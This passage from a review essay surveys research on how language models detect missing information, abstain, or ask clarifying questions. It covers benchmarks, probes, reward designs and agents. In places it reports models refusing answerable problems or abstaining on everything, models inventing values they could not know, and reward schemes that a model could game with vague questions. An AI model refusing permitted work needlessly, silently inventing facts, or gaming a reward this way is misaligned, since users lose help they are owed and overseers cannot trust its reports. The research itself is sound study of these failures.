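A model can also get a high abstention score by being cautious about everything. In October, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested for this with 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026). Each question had two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering", and the other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each of eight recent models abstained.

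| Model | Right answer present | Right answer removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | +11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | +6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | +10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | +2.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |

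Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The removal affected Sonnet 5's abstention slightly less than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, although the middle column alone would suggest that Sonnet 5 is far better at detecting when no option is right.

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, which is a little harsh because the models did not see the research papers, and a model that doesn't know a finding has good reason to abstain. The published accuracy figures imply that when the right answer was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one only about 3% of the time, so it seldom answered unless it knew. When the right answer was removed, it chose a wrong option 26% of the time. If its behavior on the other questions stayed the same, it abstained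 on only about a third of the questions it had been getting right and chose a wrong option on the rest.

The models weren't asked for a reason, so choosing "I abstain" could mean that a model recognized that all four answers were false or that it had no idea. The missing item is also an answer option, which is easier to define than a premise but less like what a user leaves out. Language models wrote and checked the questions without review by Arctic scientists, so an unknown number may be faulty.

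### Scoring the reason separately

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and scored the refusal and the reason for it separately. SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) consists largely of competition problems that its creators made unanswerable, for example by deleting key information, making it ambiguous, or adding an unrealistic condition. UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem) contains simpler word problems made unanswerable in similar ways. One SUM problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining the operation ⊗.

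The prompt told the models not to add assumptions. If a problem seemed to lack information or be unsolvable, they were to write "I don't know" and then give their reason. The next table shows the results on SUM in percent, including results with an intervention that Liu and colleagues designed.

| Model | Abstained | Right reason | Abstained, with intervention | Right reason, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
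| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 14.4 | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 19.4 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 41.9 | 75.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 48.2 | 78.2 | 69.0 |

Both percentages in the Qwen3-14B row are shares of all 284 unanswerable problems, including those the model tried to solve. Qwen3-14B abstained on 154 problems and gave the right reason on 137. A reply that gives a reason counts as an abstention, so 89% of the model's abstentions came with the right reason. Across the five models, this share ranged from 85% to 92% without the intervention and from 84% to 88% with it. The results on UMWP were similar, though most models abstained more often there.

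This is the best evidence in these studies that refusals can be specific, but the prompt invited a reason, so the result doesn't show how often models would volunteer one. GPT-4o wrote the reference reasons, and the model that compared them with the replies had instructions to accept a reason that captured the core idea even if it was "only partially complete". A reply might therefore get credit for mentioning only one of two missing numbers. Some of the correct reasons concern an impossible condition rather than a missing fact.

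This result differs from QuestBench's, where detecting that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with choosing the right question. The types of problem probably explain much of the difference. Noticing an undefined symbol in a formula almost amounts to naming what is missing, but in a logic puzzle with dozens of variables, a model can correctly suspect that the rules don't settle the answer and still need a long search to find the missing fact.

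### Interrupted reasoning and internal signals

Liu and colleagues divided the failures into two kinds. On SUM, Qwen3-14B gave an answer based on invented details in 17.9% of cases. In another 27.8%, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which models write. The unfinished runs gave no answer, and some might have ended in abstention with a higher limit.

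Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning to find out what the models had recognized along the way. They stopped the runs that never finished wherever the model wrote "wait", and the runs with an invented answer at paragraph breaks. At each point, they had the model answer immediately and, separately, explain why the question was unanswerable. In more than half of the unfinished runs, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these points. It could also correctly explain why the question was unanswerable in a high proportion of both kinds of failed runs.

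The request for an explanation is leading because it reveals to the model that the question is unanswerable. The immediate answers avoid this problem, but a model has many chances to say "I don't know" during a long run, and some of these replies are not well founded. When Liu and colleagues used these replies to trigger the intervention, accuracy on answerable SUM problems fell by up to six percentage points.

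Liu and colleagues also used probes to look for signs inside the models that a problem is unanswerable. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers a model produces internally as it writes, then converts the sum into a probability that the problem is unanswerable. They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems, then averaged each probe's output over the reasoning so far. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end. Given one unanswerable and one answerable problem, the probe for Qwen3-14B would assign the unanswerable one a higher probability about 94% of the time on SUM and 97% on UMWP, which was not used to train it.

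The models' internal states therefore carry information about whether a problem can be solved. But the probe is applied while the model is reasoning, when the model may already have written that something is missing, so the probe may partly detect what a reader could see in the text. The probe also doesn't identify the missing fact, since a model could have the same "unanswerable" signal for an undefined operation and a missing price.

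The intervention uses the probe to estimate, after each segment of reasoning, the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If this passes a threshold (0.6 for SUM), the program inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything undefined or missing. The program can also end the reasoning early.

In Qwen3-14B, ending the reasoning early alone cut unfinished runs from 27.8% to 13.0% but raised invented answers from 17.9% to 23.9%. Adding the message lowered invented answers to 9.5%. Accuracy on answerable problems dropped slightly, from 66.6% to 65.0%.

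Qwen3-14B abstained on 68 more problems with the intervention and gave the right reason on 59 more, although the message didn't mention the missing fact. The model could evidently diagnose many problems that it had failed to abstain on, which suggests that it wasn't merely obeying the message. It is harder to say whether it had diagnosed them before the message arrived.

### Few questions, mostly on target

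A question is more useful to a user than "I don't know" if it requests the right information. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, CRITIC-math, to test whether models ask such questions. It has 1,311 incomplete problems made from competition mathematics, some with a premise removed and some with no stated goal. In one, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer, and the solver must find the length of a hallway without being told how long the robot took to travel it.

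Five reasoning models asked for information on about 25% of problems with a missing premise when given only the problem, and on about 50% when the prompt also told them to ask if they needed to. With either prompt, they asked about the complete versions at most 8.3% of the time, so the instruction didn't simply make them ask about every problem.

When the models did ask about a missing premise, between 86% and 95% of their questions were appropriate, depending on the model and the source of the problems. This agrees well with Liu and colleagues' figures for reasons. Both sets of figures leave out the problems on which the model neither asked nor abstained, and those may have had less obvious gaps. DeepSeek R1 rewrote the problems, explained what each one lacked and judged the questions, and it was also one of the five models tested. Human reviewers checked about a tenth of the problems and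 disagreed with its verdict on only 5 of 128.

Huang, Qin and colleagues give a simpler example of how differently models can respond once they have found the gap. A user has a living room 6 meters long and asks how many 60-centimeter tiles it needs. OpenAI's o3-mini asked for the width. Qwen3 noted that the width was missing, assumed a square room and answered 100. DeepSeek R1 also noted the missing width but answered 10, the number of tiles along one side. Claude 3.7 gave the same answer without mentioning the width. Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated totals for two possible widths and invited the user to supply the real one.

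Huang, Qin and colleagues say that only o3-mini asked for information, but Gemini's reply seems at least as useful. It is close to a conditional answer, since it names the missing fact and shows how the result depends on it. Qwen3's reply is harder to grade because it names the missing premise correctly, but a customer who read only the last line would still order the wrong number of tiles.

The researchers could read the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. When these models failed to ask about a missing premise, they had recognized the need to ask in only 19% to 28% of cases. In 74% to 81%, they had tried to deal with the gap themselves, for instance by assuming a value. Huang, Qin and colleagues take these attempts as a sign that the models had noticed the gap. That is plausible for the square living room, where Qwen3's reasoning mentioned the gap, but a model can also supply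 a familiar value without noticing that it was missing.

### Early doubts and long answers

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how soon models begin to doubt that a problem can be solved. It counted a response as an abstention only if the model explicitly identified the missing premise and then either declined to answer or asked for the information, which is a stricter standard than AbstentionBench's.

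Reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing as when the problem was complete. On school mathematics problems with one number removed, DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,246 tokens and abstained 16.5% of the time. It averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete versions. GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, averaged about 200 tokens on both versions and abstained on 46.9% of the incomplete problems. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens in response to the question "What is the value of a?" and then answered 2.

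The extra text rarely contained a new idea. Models returned to the question's wording, guessed what the user might have meant, and repeated earlier steps with small changes. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each paragraph of the reasoning for doubts that the problem was solvable. On the problems with a number removed, four reasoning models expressed such doubts in 83% to 100% of their responses. The doubts appeared, on average, between the second and fourth paragraphs. DeepSeek R1's responses to these problems averaged 54 paragraphs.

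Such high rates are hard to interpret without the corresponding rates for complete problems, because a model that expressed doubt about every question would also score 100%. A model can also express doubt that a problem is solvable without identifying the missing number. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for this identification in newer models by marking the sentences that reason about missing information. The models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The people in the study took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

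### Failing to see the gap or answering anyway

If models fail to detect what is missing, they need to get better at working out what a problem requires. If they detect it and answer anyway, clearer instructions or different training rewards may be enough. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses separate prompts to judge whether a model detected the missing condition and whether it abstained.

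Fan and colleagues' results suggest that both failures happen. Besides the problems with a number removed, they used formulas with undefined variables, stories paired with unrelated questions, and a small set of competition problems with a premise removed. The table shows how often three models abstained on each type.

| Model | Undefined formulas | Mismatched questions | Missing number | Competition problems |
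|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.3 | 46.9 | 15.4 |
| o1 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 3.8 |

The most likely explanation for DeepSeek R1's 6% on the formulas is that its training rewarded it for producing answers, and a problem without an answer gave it no obvious place to stop. The model very likely recognized that values were missing, since it is easy to tell that ln(a + b) has no value until a and b have values, and it expressed doubts in every response.

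But the other two models abstained on most of the formulas and nearly all of the mismatched questions, so a general reluctance to abstain doesn't explain their much lower rates on the competition problems. Those rates suggest that the models often failed to detect what was missing when finding it took real mathematical work. Huang, Qin and colleagues likewise found that models asked for information less often as the problems got harder. A stronger instruction to abstain would do little if a model treats the problem as solved.

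*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) separates the two failures more clearly. The study tested eight vision-language models on questions about objects in rooms generated in a 3D simulator. In some images, another object hid the one in question almost completely, and the right response to most questions was "Cannot determine". The models were good at identifying whether an object was visible. Yet GPT-5-mini chose "Cannot determine" in 8.4% of the cases that called for it, and GPT-5.4 in 21.1%. GPT-4o did best, at 63.6%, but had the lowest accuracy of the eight on answerable questions. These models apparently detected that the object was hidden but still gave its location or size.

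In other images, both objects were in full view, but the camera was closer to one of them, which could make the smaller object look larger. When this happened, most models usually answered based on how large the objects looked. Zhang and colleagues probed one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probes could easily recover which object looked larger in the picture, but did little better than chance at recovering which one was larger in the room. The model seems not to have detected the conflict, so it had no basis for requesting a better view.

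Zhang and colleagues tested whether models know why they can't answer by having them choose a view that would help, which is easier to grade than a written reason. GPT-5.4 picked the informative view out of five 70.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a harder version, it was shown a misleading view and could succeed either by judging the size correctly or by abstaining and then picking the informative view. It succeeded 28.5% of the time, slightly below random guessing. GPT-5.4 could usually identify the view it needed when asked, but it seldom recognized that it needed another view.

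## Training models to ask for the missing fact

Training is probably part of the reason a model answers a problem even after detecting that a fact is missing. Reasoning models learn mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest version, a response scores 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

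### Why rewarding only answers teaches guessing

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a complete problem. Three are right and score 1. Four are wrong and one asks the user a question, and these five score 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. The average is 0.375, so each right answer gets about +1.29, while the wrong answers and the question each get about −0.77. Training therefore discourages the question as much as a wrong answer. Since an answer is sometimes right and a question always scores 0, the model learns to answer every time.

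This is harmless as long as every problem is complete. Some complete problems require a value that the text leaves out, such as the number of days in a week, and training rewards the model for supplying it. On an incomplete problem, a model with this habit may supply a price or a speed it has no way of knowing.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained several versions of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. The version trained without unanswerable problems got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, more than any other version, but refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones. When the training included unanswerable problems, the model refused 68.1% of unanswerable problems and got 57.2% of answerable ones right. The reward also subtracted a point for refusing an answerable problem, so the first version had even less incentive to refuse than if it had been rewarded only for correct answers.

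Answer-only training had a similar effect in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, which scores responses to incomplete problems from 0 for silently inventing a value to 100 for asking. The training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, while Llama 3.1 8B started at only 3.3 and rose to 6.2. It changed what Qwen3-8B did by default, but the model could still abstain when invited. When the prompt allowed it to reply "I don't know", it did so on 72.6% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, before the training and 74.1% after.

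### Judging whether a problem is complete before solving it

In May 2026, *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* introduced a training method called Judge-Then-Solve. It aims to stop models from answering after they have noticed a gap, and the study measures this with three rates:

- detection rate: the share of responses to incomplete problems whose reasoning recognizes that something is missing;
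- overall abstention rate: the share whose final answer abstains;
- abstention at detection: the second rate divided by the first.

The division makes sense only if every response that abstains has also detected a gap. Five annotators found this true of all 200 abstaining responses they checked. An LLM judge decides whether a response detected the gap, but it doesn't receive a description of the missing fact, so a response that identified the wrong fact as missing could count as a detection.

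The study's ordinary reinforcement learning already includes incomplete problems and rewards the model for abstaining on them. According to the paper's text, Qwen3-Thinking, a 30-billion-parameter model, detected the gap in 77.8% of cases after this training and abstained in 63.6%, but the results table gives a detection rate of 69.4%. The model therefore abstained after either 82% or 92% of its detections, depending on which detection rate is correct, up from 40% before training.

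Judge-Then-Solve makes the model decide whether a problem is complete before it starts to solve it. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The user asks how many slices are left. The model first lists the given facts and what the user wants to find. It then checks for missing information and notes that the problem doesn't give the total number of slices. After this check, it writes "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it has to stop reasoning and abstain.

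The model first learns this format from 1,091 worked examples, then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward that has four parts:

- format: 1 point for following the required structure;
- consistency: 1 point if the final response matches the verdict, for example by abstaining after "UNANSWERABLE";
- task: 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem or correctly answering a complete one, −1 for abstaining on a complete one, and 0 for any other answer;
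- length: up to 0.1 points either way, which favors shorter responses among failures to abstain and longer ones among failures to solve a complete problem.

The task reward determines how sure a model should be before it abstains. Let q be the probability that the problem is incomplete, and c the probability that the model would answer correctly if it were complete. Abstaining earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and answering earns (1 − q)c. Abstaining is therefore better when

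q > (1 + c) / (2 + c).

A model with full confidence in its arithmetic (c = 1) should abstain when it estimates a more than two-thirds chance that the problem is incomplete. Under an answer-only reward, abstaining would never be better than answering.

But no part of the reward depends on which fact the model names. On the pizza problem, it would get the same reward for abstaining because it didn't know the pizza's diameter as for abstaining because it didn't know the number of slices. It could also give a conditional answer: if the pizza had n slices, 5n/12 − 2 are left. This shows exactly how the answer depends on the missing number, but it would get no task reward because the reward judge's instructions count a formula with variables as a failure to abstain.

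The table shows detection and abstention rates, in percent, for Qwen3-Thinking and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the "prompt only" row, the models received an instruction to check for missing information but no training.

| Method | Qwen3 detected | Qwen3 abstained | DeepSeek detected | DeepSeek abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.9 | 21.1 | 45.3 | 18.6 |
| Prompt only | 72.8 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
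| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 88.7 | 88.5 |

With Judge-Then-Solve, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they detected a gap. The format explains part of this, because a model that has to stop at its verdict can rarely detect a gap and then carry on. DeepSeek also became much better at detecting gaps, but Qwen3 still missed more than a quarter of them, about as many as with the prompt alone.

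The training made both models more likely to refuse complete problems. Qwen3 answered 94.7% of them, down from 100%, and its reported accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. The accuracy figures seem to cover only the problems a model answered, since one variant has an accuracy of 89.0% but an answer rate of 76.8%. If so, Qwen3 solved about 88% of all complete problems after training, and DeepSeek solved about 80%, down from 92%.

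### Teaching models to act on what they notice

A model may need very little training to start abstaining. In November 2026, *AbstentionOPSD* trained Qwen3 models on a single problem, in which the solver must find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops to 20 cents a minute after 16 minutes, but the initial price is missing.

A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher, and the model being trained was the student. The teacher's prompt included an instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise, while the student's prompt contained only the problem. The student generated 32 responses, and training brought its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. Training minimized the average over tokens of Σ p log(p/q), where p is the student's probability for a possible next token, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.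 This method requires no correct answers and no label marking the problem as incomplete.

After ten updates, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86.1% of unanswerable test problems, up from 47.0%. With the instruction but no training, it abstained on 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90.6% to 87.1% after training. Training on an answerable version of the payphone problem, which included the initial price, didn't raise abstention.

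The study also found that after training, the model was less likely to give an unsupported answer when it had noticed a gap in its reasoning. The rate fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. The number of cases where it noticed a gap rose only from 316 to 356 out of 404, so the training mainly changed what the model did after noticing.

These results measure whether a model notices a gap and abstains, not whether it names the right fact. The judge for noticing accepted any explicit mention of a missing premise, ambiguity or inconsistency, without comparing it with the fact that was missing. Another of the study's experiments suggests that the model had learned a general willingness to abstain. Abstention on unanswerable problems still rose to 76.2% after training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question supplied. For the payphone problem, the most useful reply would be that the call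 costs 16r + 4 dollars if the initial price is r dollars a minute. But the judge for this type of problem marks formulas with variables as unsupported answers, as does the Judge-Then-Solve reward.

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for stopping soon after they noticed a gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

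r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n,

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences gets 0.625. If it had stopped after 12 sentences, it would have got about 0.92.

Across four models, the average abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose by 17.5 percentage points according to the results section, though the abstract gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by about 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The study measured only whether models abstained. The judge that located sentence k checked whether a sentence mentioned missing information, but not what that information was, so a model could earn the full reward while asking for something irrelevant.

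In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (July 2026) examined seven models' internal states without training the models. They trained one probe to predict whether a mathematics problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's response treated it as solvable. The probes relied on different directions in the models' internal states, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 would mean the same direction. When the prompt hinted strongly that a problem was unsolvable, the second probe's prediction alone changed in 27% to 55% of cases, and the first's alone changed in 8% to 13%. The hint seems to have affected how the models were going to respond more than their internal representation of whether the problem was solvable.

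Adding these directions to the internal states made two Qwen models abstain more often but had no effect on Gemma and Llama models. There is therefore less evidence outside the Qwen family that models recognize an unsolvable problem but don't say so. The models in *AbstentionOPSD* were also all from the Qwen family. Xiros and colleagues measured only whether a model treated a problem as unsolvable, and some of their problems contained contradictions instead of missing facts.

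### Rewarding questions more than refusals

All of these training methods treat abstention as the goal. In August 2026, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* introduced Ask-Condition-Abstain training, which rewards asking a question or giving a conditional answer more than abstaining. It uses 120,000 incomplete problems, which language models created from complete ones. The models split each complete problem into background, conditions and a question, then wrote out the solution as a reasoning graph, with arrows running from the conditions through intermediate results to the answer. This graph shows which conditions the answer requires. The models then removed or weakened one of these conditions, recorded the gap, and rewrote the problem so that it still sounded natural.

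One problem describes a contest with ten questions. A right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29. If she got c right, then 5c − 2(10 − c) = 29, so c = 7. The incomplete version omits how many points a right answer earns and a wrong one loses. If those values are a and b, then c = (29 + 10b)/(a + b).

The training divides responses into five types. For each type, the table gives an invented reply to Olivia's problem, the reply's reward in training, and its score on the study's Missing-Premise Benchmark.

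| Type | Example | Reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "How many points is each answer worth?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Conditional answer | "(29 + 10b)/(a + b)" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming +5 and −2, she got 7 right." | −0.3 | 25 |
| Silent invention | "She got 7 right." | −1.0 | 0 |

Human experts checked all 274 problems in the benchmark. The next table compares three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The second rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" on the same incomplete problems. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 and AIME 2024 contain harder competition problems. The problems in all three sets are complete.

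| Measure | Answers only | "I don't know" | Ask-Condition-Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-Premise Benchmark | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| UMWP, same scale | 8.8 | 45.7 | 51.5 |
| UMWP, abstained when invited (%) | 74.1 | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| GSM8K (%) | 93.9 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 93.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 64.6 | 63.3 | 64.2 |

The refusal-trained model abstained more often on UMWP but scored lower, as one would expect on a scale that gives an abstention only half marks. A model that abstained on every problem would score 50, so the score of 51.7 is less impressive than it looks beside 8.7. Changing about 16 of the 274 responses from an abstention to a question would produce the three-point lead over refusal training. The lead was larger for Qwen3-14B (57.2 to 49.4) and slightly smaller for Llama 3.1 8B (53.6 to 51.3).

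Qwen3-8B scored 2.4 points lower on GSM8K with this method than with answer-only training, and less than one point lower on each set of competition problems. Qwen3-14B scored 4.2 points lower on GSM8K. The size of these drops depends on how many of the training problems are incomplete. In a shorter run with Qwen3-8B, increasing the share from 10% to 50% raised the benchmark score from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 82.1% and AIME accuracy from 63.3% to 52.6%. The main experiments used about 30%.

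### Whether the reward checks the question

A question helps Olivia only if it is about the scoring rule. The paper describes a reward that takes account of whether the model locates the missing premise, but its formula depends only on the type of response. The appendices list five categories as the reward judge's only possible outputs. Benchmark scoring also assigns each response to one category, and each category has a fixed score. In neither case does the paper describe comparing the response with the recorded gap.

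"How long did the contest last?" might therefore earn the full reward. A careful judge could reject it, since the top category is labelled as asking for "the missing premise", but the judge would have to work out what was missing. The judge would find it even harder to reject "Could you give me the missing information?", which a model could ask about any problem. The complete problems in the training set should discourage needless questions, but they don't discourage vague ones. The benchmark has no answerable versions of its problems, so a model that always asked the same vague question could score 100.

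Three experts checked a sample of the judge's labels and agreed with about 98% of them for GPT-5's responses and 95% for another model's. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish the five types. But the experts used the same labels, so their agreement doesn't show that the questions were about the right fact. They also didn't check responses from the models trained to ask, and those models are the most likely to have learned to ask questions for the reward.

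The benchmark scores are therefore evidence that training changed the type of response, not that the models learned to name the missing fact. A stricter test could compare each question with the recorded gap, and it would be easy to add because experts had already verified the gap for every benchmark problem. Another limitation is that each exchange ends with the model's question. If a simulated user replied, as in some training for agents that ask users questions, an irrelevant question would leave the model no closer to an answer.

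### Rewarding the right fact

Liang and colleagues used a reward that does depend on what the model names. On an unanswerable problem, the model gets 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a small language model judges that its explanation matches a reference explanation. In one example, a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan x) = x, and the user asks for x² + y without giving the value of y. A model that replies "I don't know" but names something other than the value of y as missing gets 0.3 instead of 1.

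This also makes it riskier to refuse without knowing what is missing. The reward for answerable problems is the same as the Judge-Then-Solve task reward, so the earlier calculation still applies with the new values, ignoring the points for format. A model that is certain of its arithmetic and can name the gap should refuse if the problem is more than 67% likely to be unanswerable. If it can't name the gap, the threshold rises to 87%.

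Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. The table separates the effects of the worked examples, the reinforcement learning and the reward for naming the missing premise. Each figure is a percentage of either the unanswerable or the answerable problems.

| Training | Refused unanswerable | Refused and named the gap | Solved answerable | Refused answerable |
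|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Worked examples only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 53.3 | 12.5 |
| Both, no reward for naming | 64.5 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| Both, with reward for naming | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |

In the third row, the model trained without worked examples refused nearly as often as the fully trained version, but only 13% of its refusals named the gap, compared with 81%. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally. The untrained model almost never named a gap, so it had few chances to receive the extra 0.7 for doing so, but it could get 0.3 just by refusing.

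Rewarding the model for naming the gap had a much smaller effect than the worked examples. It raised the share of unanswerable problems with a correctly named gap from 50.2% to 55.1%, and the share of refusals that named the gap from 78% to 81%. Differences this small could come from variation between training runs. The penalty for refusing answerable problems had a larger effect. Without it, the model named the gap in 63.8% of the unanswerable problems but also refused 36.2% of the answerable ones.

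OpenAI's o4-mini graded the explanations in this test by comparing them with references from DeepSeek-V3. A valid explanation that differed from the reference could count as wrong, and the comparison may favor models that write like DeepSeek-V3. The test still measures whether models can name the missing premise more directly than the other training studies do.

On this test, a larger model did better without training. Qwen2.5 32B named the gap in 30.7% of the unanswerable problems when given only the problem, and in 60.1% when the prompt included five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point. The model could evidently name many of the gaps already, and one unanswerable example was enough to show that naming them was part of the task.

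## Clarifying questions in conversation and in agents' work

A model that can name a missing fact can also ask the user for it. Unlike a stated premise, a question such as "When does the 9:10 arrive?" leaves the value open because the model doesn't know it. A grader can judge a premise by whether it completes the argument, but judging a question requires considering what each answer the user might give would change.

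Identifying missing information matters most for agents, because they act on their guesses. An agent that guesses wrong may edit the wrong file before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

### What a question is worth

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, studied posts on technical help forums. In their example, someone wants help with settings on a computer that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A helper could ask which release of Ubuntu it runs, what make of wifi card it has, or whether it runs one exact release on one exact type of processor. The first question is the best, because the user can probably answer it and the answer would help. The make of the wifi card is unlikely to affect the advice, and the third question is too narrow, because "no" would leave almost every possibility open.

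Rao and Daumé express this as an expected value. For a post p and a question q, the value is

Σ P(a | p, q) × U(p + a),

where the sum covers the possible answers a, P is the probability of getting that answer, and U measures how useful the post would be with the answer added. This is enough to rank questions. To decide whether to ask at all, one also has to subtract the usefulness of the post as it stands and the cost of asking.

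Suppose an agent has to book Ravi's train but doesn't know which seat he wants or when his meeting starts. He is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong one would bother him about as much as losing $2. His meeting probably starts at 10:30, but there is a 10% chance that it starts at 9:30. The 9:10 train arrives at 9:40, so he would miss a 9:30 start, which would cost him $100. The 8:10 would get him there on time either way but costs $15 more.

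If the agent asks nothing, it should book the 9:10 and pick a seat at random, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 2 = $11. If it asks about the meeting, it needs the more expensive train only one time in ten, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 15 + 0.5 × 2 = $2.50. The table compares the two questions. Its second column gives the entropy of each unknown, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how uncertain the agent is about it.

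| Question | Uncertainty removed | Expected loss after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window or aisle? | 1 bit | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| When does the meeting start? | 0.47 bits | $2.50 | $8.50 |

The agent is less sure about the seat, but asking about the meeting is worth more than eight times as much. If it asked about whatever it was least sure of, it would get Ravi a window seat but still have a 10% chance of making him late.

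The information-gain account ranks questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write the gain from a question Q as

E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)],

where H is entropy, G is the user's goal, x is the conversation so far, and the average is over the possible answers A. This has the practical advantage that nobody has to put a price on each mistake. But it would prefer the question about the seat, unless the designer defines the goal narrowly enough to leave seats out.

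Several questions can be good on either account. Rao and Daumé had pairs of experts pick the best of ten questions for each of 500 posts. The experts seldom agreed on the best (a kappa of 0.15), but agreement rose to 0.87 when one expert's favorite only had to be acceptable to the other. For about half of the posts, both experts accepted more than three of the ten questions. A grader who accepts only one question will therefore reject other good ones, and the same is true of premises.

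### Questions over several turns

Two datasets from 2020, ClariQ and AmbigQA, helped establish clarification as a task for language models. According to *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), both cover requests with more than one valid reading, in short exchanges where asking a question has almost no downside. They therefore test ambiguity more than missing facts. QuestBench later tested missing facts, but had models choose their question from a list.

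Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested whether models could gather the information they needed by interacting with another system. Their benchmark, AR-Bench, has detective cases, situation puzzles and number-guessing games. Models often failed to get the information or to use it once they had it. Searching through possible lines of questioning helped only modestly, as did further training.

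A guessing game has no single withheld fact for the model to ask about, because the best question at each turn depends on what earlier answers have ruled out. A win shows that the questions worked as a whole, but a loss doesn't show which question was poor, or whether the model asked good questions and then reasoned badly. Agent benchmarks in 2026 are more often made by removing known pieces of information from a complete task, so a grader can in principle check each question against what was removed.

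### Matching each question to a missing fact

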